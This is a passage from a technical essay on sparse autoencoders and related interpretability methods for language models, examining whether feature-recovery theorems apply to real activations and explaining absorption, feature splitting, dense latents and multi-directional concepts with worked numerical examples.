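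A transcoder captures only how one block uses a feature. In a transformer, A can bypass the block through the residual stream and affect a later layer, and the transcoder would not capture that effect. And later layers might not use what the block writes about B. Two networks that are identical up to the block's output get the same transcoder, even if their later layers differ.

A perfect fit doesn't guarantee recovery of the true features. Tang and colleagues prove that, for transcoders as well as SAEs, a dictionary can have zero approximate loss without containing any true feature. Their proof concerns the optimisation problem, so it doesn't show how often trained transcoders learn such a dictionary.

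A transcoder could even hide a dense mixture. If it learned to predict the theorem's hidden layer from ordinary inputs, exact atoms would fit almost as well as the network's impure weights. The transcoder might then withstand attacks that fool the network, and an auditor who tested the transcoder instead of the network would overestimate the network's robustness.

### Gradient-aware SAEs

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep the SAE but change how TopK selects its active latents. Their selection also uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in the activations would affect the output. A simple version scores each latent by multiplying its value by the slope of the output along its direction. If latent A has value 1 and slope 0, its score is 0. If latent B has value 0.3 and slope 2, its score is 0.6, so TopK selects B when only one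 latent can be active.

Olmo and colleagues argue that standard SAEs tend to neglect features with small activations but strong effects. At equal sparsity, reconstructions from their own SAEs preserved the network's performance better than those from standard SAEs. They also report evidence that their SAEs' latents were more effective on average for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations.

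Gradients can help predict the effects of interventions. Guo and colleagues used them to predict whether setting a latent to zero would raise or lower a model's score for the answer. Across four model–SAE combinations, the predicted sign was correct in 91–97% of the cases where the intervention had an effect. Predictions from a linear fit to recorded activations and outputs were correct in only 17–35%.

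But a gradient describes only small changes around one activation. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, a small change in one may barely affect the output, so both could score near zero even though the network needs at least one of them. A latent's effect can also depend on the prompt, and a single importance score for each latent would not show this variation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering sometimes pushes a model's behaviour in the opposite direction from the one intended.

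### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition writes the network's weights, rather than its activations, as a sum of components. It trains the components so that only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on each input. Researchers first tested this approach in 2025 on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, which is much easier than decomposing a language model.

The argument from identical activations doesn't apply if the decomposition includes the later layers' weights. Two networks that read different features from the same activations have different weights in those layers, so their components must differ too. But many sets of components add up to the same weights, because adding any matrix to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the sum unchanged. The result therefore depends on the training criteria used to choose among decompositions.

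An exact decomposition of Allen-Zhu and Li's network would have to contain the dense mixture, because the mixture is part of the weights. But training the decomposition on ordinary inputs would do little to separate the mixture from the atoms. It could remain spread across the components for individual atoms, or end up in a component that is almost never needed for ordinary inputs. As with end-to-end SAEs, finding the mixture would probably require inputs on which it changes the answer.

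## Do the theorems reach the deep layers where autoencoders are used?

In the neuron-level theorem, neurons take the data directly as input, so we can compare their weights with the atoms. At layer 20 of a transformer, a neuron's input is a vector computed by the layers below, and nobody has a list of the true directions in that vector. We have to define what an atom would be there before we can ask whether an SAE recovers the atoms.

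Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up one fixed vector for each token. At the input, these vectors are the atoms, and each position in the text starts with one of them. Deeper layers contain directions that earlier layers passed on and features that they computed.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose pairs of a word and its role in the sentence, such as "chef as object", as one candidate for these deeper atoms. They tested this on sentences of a single form, such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For each sentence, they added up one vector per word-role pair and compared the sum with the model's vector at the full stop. The sums explained more than 60% of the variance in each of three language models, and more than 90% in models built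 to represent whole sentences.

On this account, each sentence activates three of 159 directions, which is the kind of structure an SAE is designed to find. But Zhang and McCoy specified the pairs in advance, and their sentences contain little else. Even these simple data do not meet the co-occurrence condition of the SAE recovery theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. If the words vary independently and evenly, a given verb appears in 20% of the sentences with a given subject, but the theorem's limit for 159 features is well below 8%.

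### Directions that pass through a linear map

Suppose that an early layer's activations are a sparse sum of directions, h = Σⱼ zⱼuⱼ, and that a later part of the network multiplies h by a matrix W. The result is

Wh = Σⱼ zⱼ(Wuⱼ)

W changes each feature's direction from uⱼ to Wuⱼ but leaves the code z unchanged, so the later activations are just as sparse and the features co-occur just as often. An SAE could still recover the new directions if they remain incoherent and no Wuⱼ is so short that the sparsity penalty removes it.

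The feature directions u₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and u₂ = (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular. If W doubles the first coordinate, it maps them to (1.41, 0.71) and (1.41, −0.71), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If W instead sets the second coordinate to zero, it maps both to (0.71, 0), and no SAE can tell the two features apart using the later activations.

The more unevenly W stretches space, the more similar it can make two perpendicular directions. Let κ be the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. The cosine similarity of the two directions after applying W is then at most (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1). This is 0.6 for κ = 2, as in the example, and less than 0.1 for κ = 1.1. But the effect can build up with depth. Ten maps applied in sequence, each with κ = 1.1, can have a combined κ of 2.6, which allows a similarity of 0.74.

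Attention, the part of a transformer layer that moves information between positions, comes closest to this case. For a fixed set of attention weights, it sums linearly transformed vectors from several positions. The feature directions remain distinguishable if they stay incoherent after the transformation, but the sum combines the codes of several positions, so more features are active at once. If five positions contribute three features each, the sum can contain 15.

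### Forty outputs in one vector

Researchers often fit SAEs to the residual stream. A typical layer adds to it the output a of its attention part and then the output m of its feed-forward block. After 20 layers, the vector at one position is

h₂₀ = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₂₀ + m₂₀)

where e is the token's starting vector. As Shi and colleagues explain, a direction that one layer writes stays in this sum until a later one adds a component that cancels it. Directions from all earlier layers therefore accumulate in a space whose size never grows.

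Suppose the stream has 1,000 dimensions and each of the 40 outputs uses 400 directions of its own. The directions within each output could all be perpendicular, but the outputs have 16,000 directions in total. For that many directions, the classical guarantee of a unique sparsest code covers at most 16 active features. If each output contributes only one active feature, 40 are active by layer 20, which is more than the guarantee covers.

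The number of active features matters more than the total number. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) that a single linear map can read every combination of k active features only if the number of dimensions grows almost as fast as k². Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten active features need about 100 dimensions, while 40 need about 1,600, more than the stream in the example has. A search for the sparsest code needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions for n features, or roughly 240 for 40 active features in the example. An SAE's encoder lies between these methods, since it applies a ReLU after its linear map but doesn't search.

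These counts assume that no layer reuses or erases a direction. Real layers can do both, and they can also change an existing direction. If a later layer reads a feature along u = (1, 0) and adds half as much along (0, 1), the feature's direction becomes (1, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the old one. An SAE fitted above that layer would learn a different column for the same feature.

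In a 2024 report described by Shi and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues fitted a single dictionary to several layers at once. Many of its latents had sizeable decoder columns at most layers, and their directions drifted from layer to layer. The drift could mean that several layers form a feature jointly, or that one layer forms it and later ones amplify it. Shi and colleagues found no published bound on how many features a network can spread across layers.

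### Features that a layer computes

A network that only passed directions along would gain little from depth. Its later layers have to compute new features from earlier ones. The simplest example is a conjunction. If z₁ and z₂ are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute "atom 1 and atom 2" as

ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1)

which is 1 if both atoms are present and 0 otherwise. Let the layer write this value along a new direction v. Whenever v appears, so do both atoms, so its co-occurrence with each of them is 1. That is far above the recovery theorem's limit of 1/√n.

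Disjunctions have the same problem as conjunctions, since "atom 1 or atom 2" is present whenever atom 1 is. More generally, if a computed feature can appear only when at least one of r earlier features is present, then at least one of those r features must be present in at least 1/r of the computed feature's occurrences. To meet the condition in a dictionary of 65,536 features, the computed feature would have to depend on far more than 256 earlier features without relying heavily on any of them.

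The condition is only sufficient, so an SAE might still find v. But the sparsity penalty works against it. If u₁, u₂ and v are perpendicular and have length 1, both of the following dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly:

| Atoms present | Activation | Code with columns u₁, u₂, v | Code with columns u₁, u₂, (u₁ + u₂ + v)/1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | u₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
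| 2 only | u₂ | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | u₁ + u₂ + v | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1.73) |

When both atoms are present, the true dictionary needs three active latents, whose values add up to 3. The merged dictionary needs one latent with a value of 1.73. Minimising either the L1 penalty or the number of active latents therefore favours the merged dictionary. The SAE's encoder can also produce the merged code in one pass. For example, the latent for atom 1 can have an encoder direction along u₁ − u₂, so that it turns off when atom 2 is also present.

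The merged latent is useful for detection because it is active exactly when the conjunction holds. But its column has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with v, so adding that column to the activations also adds both atoms. The latent for atom 1 also does not activate on some inputs that contain atom 1, which is a form of absorption.

The theorem covers neither the true dictionary, which violates the co-occurrence condition, nor the merged one, whose columns overlap. A computed feature therefore falls outside the guarantee as long as its parts stay in the residual stream. Later layers are there to compute such features, and a researcher would hope to find them at layer 20 and not at layer 1.

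### Sparse coding with several layers

One line of theory extends the sparse coding model itself to several layers. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, assume that the code of one layer is itself a sparse combination of atoms from another dictionary:

x = D₁γ₁, γ₁ = D₂γ₂, γ₂ = D₃γ₃, …

The columns of D₁ are atoms of the data, and the columns of the product D₁D₂ are larger patterns, which Papyan and colleagues call molecules. Each dictionary is convolutional, meaning it repeats the same small patterns at every position of an image or signal.

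Under this model, an ordinary network is an algorithm for finding the codes. Multiplying the input by the transpose of D₁, subtracting a threshold and applying a ReLU gives an estimate of γ₁. Repeating these steps with D₂ gives an estimate of γ₂. Papyan and colleagues also prove that the codes are unique if each local window at every layer has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzero entries, the classical limit for that layer's dictionary.

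An SAE fitted to γ₁ would have exactly the data it needs, but only because Papyan and colleagues assume that γ₁ is a sparse combination of the columns of D₂. They treat the network's weights as already trained and fixed, so they don't show that training produces such layers. Their uniqueness theorem also takes the dictionaries as known, whereas an SAE has to learn them.

The condition is hard to meet because it applies to all layers at once. If the columns of D₁ overlap by up to 0.1, γ₁ can have at most five nonzero entries in a window, but two molecules made of three atoms each, with none shared, need six. *Multi-Layer Sparse Coding* (2018) calls such uniqueness guarantees too restrictive. It also considers a version that skips the intermediate layers and treats the product of all the dictionaries as a single dictionary, much as Wuⱼ does for a direction in a later layer.

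Another difficulty is that the error bounds for layer-by-layer estimation grow with depth, as *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling* (2017) points out. Any estimate of γ₁ is slightly wrong, so it may have no exact sparse code in D₂.

Unlike a transformer, the layered model also avoids the conjunction problem. An SAE fitted to γ₁ needs columns only for the molecules, since the atoms are the coordinates of γ₁. In a transformer's residual stream, simple features and the features computed from them are all directions in the same space.

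### A theorem about training deep networks

*Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) analyses the training of deep networks. The networks square each neuron's input instead of applying a ReLU, and have connections that skip layers. The task is to imitate an unknown network of the same form, in which each layer contributes much less to the output than the one before. The paper proves that a variant of gradient descent, starting from random weights, learns this task with time and data that grow polynomially with the input dimension d.

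They explain the process with the target function

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The lower layers should learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the higher ones should use that result to compute the last term. If only the lower layers train, they also fit part of the last term and may learn (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which mixes x₃ into the first feature. Once the higher layers train as well, they fit the last term and x₃ drops out of the first feature. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar effect in AlexNet, where the first layer's features stopped improving when it trained alone and improved again when the other layers trained too.

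This is a reason for caution about any theorem meant to predict a layer's features from the data alone, because how clean those features are also depends on what the layers above have learned. The two-layer network in the neuron-level theorem has no later trained layers that could have this effect.

The theorem doesn't provide the sparse directions an SAE needs. Its inputs can be standard Gaussian vectors, in which practically every coordinate is nonzero, and its guarantee concerns the network's prediction error.

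It also covers very few layers at realistic sizes. The width of layer ℓ in the target network is about d^(1/2^ℓ), where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, this is ten neurons at layer 2, about three at layer 3 and fewer than two at layer 4. Ignoring constants, a target with two neurons at layer 20 would need a d with more than 300,000 digits.

### Computing with shared neurons

Other theorems show that a layer can compute more features than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes, for every pair of m atoms, whether both are present. Each neuron reads a small random subset of the atoms and is active when at least two of them are present. The average of the neurons that read both atoms 1 and 2 indicates whether both are present. Other atoms sometimes activate the same neurons, but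 if few atoms are present at a time, the average stays close to the right answer.

For a fixed number of active atoms and a fixed error, the required width grows only with powers of log m, or roughly as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Although this growth is slow, the required width is still very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million atoms, the factor (log m)⁸ is about 25 billion. With an error tolerance of 0.1 and other constants set to 1, the layer would need 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as it would take to give each pair of atoms its own neuron.

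Still, the construction shows what an SAE might find in such a layer. If only atoms 1 and 2 are present, every neuron that reads both has the value 1, and all others are zero. This pattern is a fixed direction that represents the conjunction. With three atoms present, the activation is nearly the sum of three such patterns. It differs only at the rare neurons that read all three atoms, which have the value 2 instead of 3. The layer's output is therefore close to a sparse sum of directions, one for each pair of atoms present.

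This output doesn't include the atoms, so no conjunction appears alongside its parts, but conjunctions that share an atom still appear together too often. Suppose there are 100 atoms, and each input contains three chosen at random. The atoms form 4,950 pairs, so co-occurrence has to be well below 0.014. When "1 and 2" is present, "1 and 3" is also present in one case out of 98, or 0.010, which is not well below 0.014. With four atoms per input, this rises to 0.020. This layer therefore fails the condition even without a residual stream, although a layer that computed fewer conjunctions could meet it.

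Hänni and colleagues also alternate computing layers with layers that reduce errors, which allows very deep networks. In such a network, small changes to the activations should have little effect on the output. They cite an experiment on GPT-2 small that found regions of activation space where this holds, and call it weak evidence for error correction.

Hänni and colleagues don't analyse training, but they prove that a wide layer with random weights already makes all pairwise conjunctions readable. A feature can therefore be readable even though training never produced it and no later layer uses it. For this reason, they advise caution about how many of the features that SAEs identify play a part in the model's computation.

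In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit show that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. According to Shi and colleagues, a layer of width w can store a number of sparse features that is exponential in w. But a network design with a few layers of that width can compute at most about w²/log w conjunctions if it must be able to handle any list of them through its choice of weights. For 1,000 neurons, this is about 145,000 if the constants are 1. A network built for one particular list could compute more. Adler and Shavit's construction comes close to the limit, but they again choose the weights and don't show that training would find them.

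Small experiments have begun to test what networks learn in training. In a 2025 experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the network's random embedding and skip connection, which had added a small linear mixture of the features to the target. The advantage vanished when they removed this mixture. The experiment with a fourth-power loss showed that training can still find shared computation, but no theorem yet predicts when it will.

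### What matching predictions determine

Klindt and colleagues base their argument for SAEs on a different kind of result, in which training to predict recovers hidden variables up to a linear map. A short calculation shows where such results come from. A language model's last step gives each possible next token y the score w_y · h(x), where h(x) is the model's final activation vector and w_y is a learned vector for that token. The probability of y is proportional to the exponential of its score.

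Suppose two networks assign the same probabilities on every input. The difference between the scores of any two tokens y and t must then be equal in both networks:

(w_y − w_t) · h(x) = (w′_y − w′_t) · h′(x)

If h has d entries, then d such equations whose left-hand vectors are linearly independent determine h(x) as a linear function of h′(x). If the process that generated the text had the same form, with hidden variables in place of h′, a network that predicted perfectly would contain those variables up to a linear map.

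The calculation assumes perfect predictions and doesn't establish that gradient descent reaches them or that the resulting directions suit an SAE. If the hidden variables are sparse, each variable gets a fixed direction and the code stays sparse, as with Wuⱼ. But nothing makes the directions incoherent (nearly orthogonal). Doubling the first coordinate of h and halving the first coordinate of every w_y leaves all predictions unchanged but can raise the cosine similarity of two features from 0 to 0.6. As in Klindt and colleagues' argument, recovering all the variables also rules out superposition.

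The calculation also applies only to the final vector, because it is the only one the scores depend on linearly. Two networks that make identical predictions can have quite different vectors at layer 20.

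## Do real activations look like the data the theorems assume?

Whether the recovery theorems apply to a language model depends on the statistics of its activations. Allen-Zhu and Li make assumptions about a network's inputs, while the training theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, by Chen and colleagues, makes similar ones about activations:

| Property | Allen-Zhu and Li | Chen and colleagues |
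|---|---|---|
| Few active features | fewer than about √d | a constant number |
| Similar frequencies | the same order for all atoms | equal up to logarithmic factors |
| Little dependence | independent coefficients | co-occurrence well below 1/√n |
| One fixed direction per feature | yes | yes |
| Little residual | noise is small along each atom | no residual |

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so most available measurements describe the latents of trained SAEs. These measurements can be misleading, because when an SAE splits a feature into several latents, the latents' frequencies and correlations differ from the feature's.

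### How many features are active at once

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) was an early attempt to measure sparsity. It fitted a dictionary to activations and divided the average sum of the coefficients by the average largest coefficient. Codes with three equal coefficients score 3, and codes with coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 score 2. The paper's preferred score also includes the reconstruction error.

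On synthetic data, this score matched the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. Token vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and other small models scored within this reliable range and well below random Gaussian vectors. In four small BERT models, every layer appeared sparse, with the first and last layers the sparsest. These results fit the sparse coding model, but the score measures the number of active features only if that model is correct.

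In later work, researchers usually choose the number of active latents themselves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with 64, 128 or 256 active latents. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that too few active latents led to mixtures of correlated features, and too many allowed other mixtures. They concluded that many commonly used SAEs have too few.

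Numbers this large already make the co-occurrence condition hard to meet. The smaller SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues have 32,768 latents. For that many features, Chen and colleagues' condition requires each feature to be present in well below 0.55% of another's occurrences. If 256 latents were active at a time, independently and equally often, the share would be about 0.8%. With 64 active, it would be 0.2%, which is under the limit but not by much.

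### Features that are almost always present

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether SAE training creates them, they took activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by the same number of sparser latents, the new SAE still learned dense latents, so the dense signals are in the activations.

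Several of these latents track a token's distance from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. Every token has such a distance, so there is no reason to expect this signal to be sparse. Another latent affects how uncertain the model's prediction is. When Sun and colleagues removed its direction, the entropy of the output changed, and the change was smaller when they also froze the normalisation step before the output.

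Most of the latents active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction, because the L1 penalty favors such pairs. Suppose a signal takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often along one direction. An SAE with a single latent has to put its offset at −2, so its latent values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2. With two opposite latents and the offset at 0, the latent values add up to only 1.2 on average.

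Dorrell proves that, for a small penalty, a one-dimensional signal needs only one latent if it is at its minimum more than half the time. Otherwise, it needs a pair of opposite latents. The optimal offset is the median, so neither latent in a pair is active more than half the time. This agrees with the range of about 10% to 50% that Sun and colleagues describe. A position signal can therefore appear as two latents, neither of which represents the whole signal.

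Dense features violate the co-occurrence condition even if they are independent of all other features. An independent feature that is active on 30% of tokens is also active on 30% of the tokens where any other feature is active. The condition's limit on this co-occurrence rate is 0.8% for 16,384 features.

Most latents are much rarer. In an SAE with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small, Dorrell found about 3,700 that were active on more than 0.5% of tokens and about 8,800 on more than 0.2%. The remaining 64% were active on 0.2% of tokens or fewer. The grouped training method of Chen and colleagues is a sensible response to this spread in frequency, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

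### Concepts that depend on one another

Bhalla and colleagues measured dependence between latents with an Ising model, which physicists developed for interacting magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of active latents the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ accounts for direct dependence between latents i and j. If all latents were independent, every Jᵢⱼ would be zero. Among latents for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings were strong within each concept and weak between concepts. When Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by their couplings, they also found a set they had not looked for, which represents degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

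Some couplings are negative because latents for different parts of a concept, such as Wednesday and Thursday, exclude one another. This violates Allen-Zhu and Li's independence assumption but not Chen and colleagues' condition, which only limits how often features appear together.

Positive dependence is harder to accommodate. Dorrell describes a GPT-2 latent that is active almost exclusively on the first 40 tokens of a context. A second latent, also limited to early tokens, was active 1,369 times, and the first was active in 418 of those cases, or 31%. The limit for 24,576 features is 0.6%. This pair isn't typical, because Dorrell chose it after finding that the second latent becomes nested in the first when the SAE is applied to another layer, but the condition has to hold for every pair.

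### Concepts with more than one direction

In the sparse coding model, a feature can vary only in strength, but some concepts vary in other ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and colours on a curved surface that encodes hue and lightness. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's token probabilities also changed gradually, so the model responds to positions between the days.

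Such circles refute the assumption that each concept has one direction, but they don't refute every form of linear representation. Shi and colleagues note that the circles for days, months and years found by Engels and colleagues (2025) lie in two-dimensional subspaces, from which a linear map can recover the position on the circle.

An SAE could represent a circle with a few latents that span its plane. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variance. Averaged over five types of SAE, the explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the concept occupies. Individual latents covered parts of a concept. Among the latents for calendar years, some were active on years with a particular final digit, and so every ten years, while others carried information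 about the decade.

The L1 penalty encourages a sparse autoencoder to give each day of the week its own latent, even when the days lie on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every day exactly, with latent values that sum to 1.27 on average. Seven latents, one for each day, can do the same with values that sum to only 1. Each of the seven is a good detector for its day, but none shows that the days form a cycle.

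Day latents also work poorly for steering. Adding Wednesday's column at full strength to a Tuesday activation gives a vector that points midway between the two days and is 1.8 times as long as it should be, so it lies off the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single latents often fails.

The circle would also pass a sparsity test, because only one of the seven latents is active at a time. So a low count of active latents is not evidence that concepts are single directions.

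A single direction can also stand for different concepts in different texts. Sun and colleagues found a pair of opposite latents that separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model along such directions and had a language model judge which of the pair's concepts each completion matched. For the eleven pairs with the best results, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when given examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when given examples from other texts. These directions may have an abstract meaning that nobody has identified, but a fixed label for such a latent would be wrong in most contexts.

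### What the sparse sum leaves out

Real SAEs leave a sizeable part of each activation unexplained. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report a fit by Engels and colleagues (2025) for the unexplained share of the variance:

0.186 + 2.708 · L^(−0.317)

where L is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. According to the fit, 18.6% would remain however wide the SAE became, although this extrapolates beyond the widths they tested.

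Part of this residual comes from the fitting method, since an L1 penalty makes latent values too small and some latents never become active. The residual's share therefore doesn't measure how far activations are from a sparse sum. But the residual is also more structured than independent noise. A linear function of the activation predicts its squared length with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Larger SAEs also tend to make their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues propose that activations contain a dense component in addition to the sparse sum, and that a sparse dictionary would miss this component even with perfect training.

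### Conditions that every optimum meets

Since the assumptions fail in several ways, we can't use the recovery theorems to predict what an SAE returns on real activations. Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose. He takes the L1 loss with penalty weight 2λ and chooses each code to minimize it directly, without an encoder. At an optimum, no small change can lower the loss. Dorrell considers changes that add a little of the other latents' activity to latent i, and derives a condition that relates the columns' directions to when the latents are active.

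Let rⱼ be the value of latent j on one example, divided by its average over all examples. It is zero whenever the latent is off. Now take all examples on which latent i is off and write down the vector r − 1 for each of them, with one entry per latent. The condition is

−(cos θᵢ₁, …, cos θᵢ_L) ∈ convex hull of {r − 1 : cᵢ = 0}

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between columns i and j. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of these vectors. In words, the other latents must still vary enough while latent i is off, and how much is enough depends on the angles between the columns.

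For two latents that are sometimes off together, the condition becomes

1 − cos θᵢⱼ ≤ the largest rⱼ while latent i is off

If latent j is active only when latent i is, the right-hand side is zero, so the cosine must be 1 and the two columns must be identical. Therefore, no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is. For example, the dictionary can't have one latent for all dogs and another for Labradors, even if the network represents both, because every Labrador is a dog.

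Real SAEs seem to follow this rule on familiar text. The frequently active latents of the GPT-2 SAE showed no violations. Dorrell then included rarer latents, for a total of 77 million pairs, and again found none.

However, the pairwise test is easy to pass. A latent that has the value 1 on 1% of tokens has an average of 0.01, so a single token where it is active and latent i is not gives an rⱼ of 100, while the left-hand side never exceeds 2. The result therefore shows that no frequently active latent is strictly nested in another, but it gives little evidence of how close the SAE is to an optimum. Dorrell also ran a stricter test on sets of up to 100 latents together and found no violations on the training text, but that search tried only 25 latents as latent i.

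### Absorption and splitting

A small example shows what happens to a nested pair. Let the parent feature "dog" have direction u and the child feature "Labrador" have direction v. Both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the child occurs only with the parent. An activation for a Labrador is then u + v. Two dictionaries can write it exactly:

| Columns | Code for another dog, u | Code for a Labrador, u + v | L1 penalty for a Labrador |
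|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| u and (u + v)/1.41 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have two latents and represent other dogs identically. With λ = 0.3 and the best latent values for each dictionary, the loss on a Labrador is 1.02 with the first and 0.76 with the second, so the second has the lower loss overall. But its "dog" latent does not activate on Labradors, which is called absorption.

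Training can reach this solution gradually. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Chanin and colleagues (2025) in which the child's column takes over a growing share δ of the parent's contribution. If the columns keep length 1, the penalty for a Labrador is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1 while the reconstruction stays exact, so no barrier separates the correct dictionary from the absorbed one.

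Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When the child occurs without the parent, the merged column fits badly, with a loss of 0.83 instead of 0.51 at λ = 0.3. But the merged dictionary still has the lower average loss until about 45% of the child's occurrences are without the parent. So weaker correlations can also distort latents, even in pairs that pass Dorrell's test.

If the SAE has enough latents, poodles and every other breed can get merged columns too. The "dog" latent then responds only to dogs that no other latent covers, and if the breeds cover all dogs, it is never active. This is feature splitting, and Dorrell treats absorption as the case in which a category is left over. After splitting, no single latent is active on all dogs, but the direction u is still part of every merged column. Each merged column has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with u, and any two merged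 columns have a similarity of 0.5 if the breeds' own directions are perpendicular.

Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 2 2B, in the latents for "short" and for words that start with "s". When they set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for the correct first letter over the other letters fell by more than 6 logits (the scores from which a model computes its probabilities). Setting any other latent to zero changed it by at most 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the first-letter direction from the "short" latent's column beforehand, which is strong evidence that this latent had taken over the general feature's role.

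Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and rose with width and sparsity. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only on first-letter spelling, and the rates depend on thresholds they set by hand.

### Very wide dictionaries

Splitting can occur without any hierarchy, because a latent that points exactly along an activation always gives the smallest L1 penalty. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one latent for every data point. Points on the same ray from the offset b can share a latent, since they differ only in strength. Points within a distance λ of b don't need a latent, so the number of rays limits how many latents are useful.

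This happens even with data that fit the sparse coding model perfectly. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular features, each activation contains one, two or three of them in equal amounts, and the offset is fixed at zero. The true dictionary has 100 columns, but the features can form 166,750 combinations, each on its own ray. An SAE with 166,750 latents would reach its lowest loss by giving each combination its own latent, because one merged latent adds less to the loss than two or three separate ones. If the strengths also vary, every different ratio between them creates a new ray.

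Real SAEs are too narrow for this, but the same pressure favours latents for common combinations. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues (2025) fitted a second SAE to the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active per column, and explained 55% of the columns' variance. Many of the original latents may therefore be combinations of simpler directions, although this test doesn't establish whether the network uses the original latents or the simpler directions.

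Makelov and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example, also described by Shi and colleagues. Their data came from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. So finer latents in a wider SAE are not evidence that the network makes finer distinctions.

### The text used to train the SAE

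An SAE learns from the text that researchers run through a network, and this text may not resemble the network's training text. Bhalla and colleagues ran 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, through Llama-3.1-8B. Sun and colleagues trained some of their SAEs for Gemma 2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

The choice of training text determines which features are frequent enough to get a latent. Suppose a feature has size 1 and occurs on 5% of tokens in computer code. With λ = 0.3, representing it lowers the average loss by about 0.005 if a fifth of the SAE's training text is code. If only one token in a thousand is code, the gain is 200 times smaller, and the SAE will probably use the latent for something else, even though the network may rely on the feature whenever it writes code.

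Frequencies also differ between languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a method that finds language-specific latents by comparing how often each latent is active in different languages. A latent that is active on every French token and no others would have a frequency of 100% in French text, 0% in English text, and 10% in an even mixture of ten languages including French.

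Dorrell applied the GPT-2 SAE, trained on OpenWebText, to other kinds of text. He looked for nested pairs and for violations among larger sets of latents. He also tested a related condition on the residual, which an optimal SAE meets if the ratio in the last column is at most 1.

| Text | Nested pairs | Larger sets that violate the condition | Residual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, C4 (web text), English Wikipedia | none | none | 0.19–0.35 |
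| The Pile | none | none | 0.45–0.81 |
| French and German Wikipedia | some | none | 0.19–0.35 |
| Computer code | some | for 2 of 25 latents tested | 1.0–1.9 |

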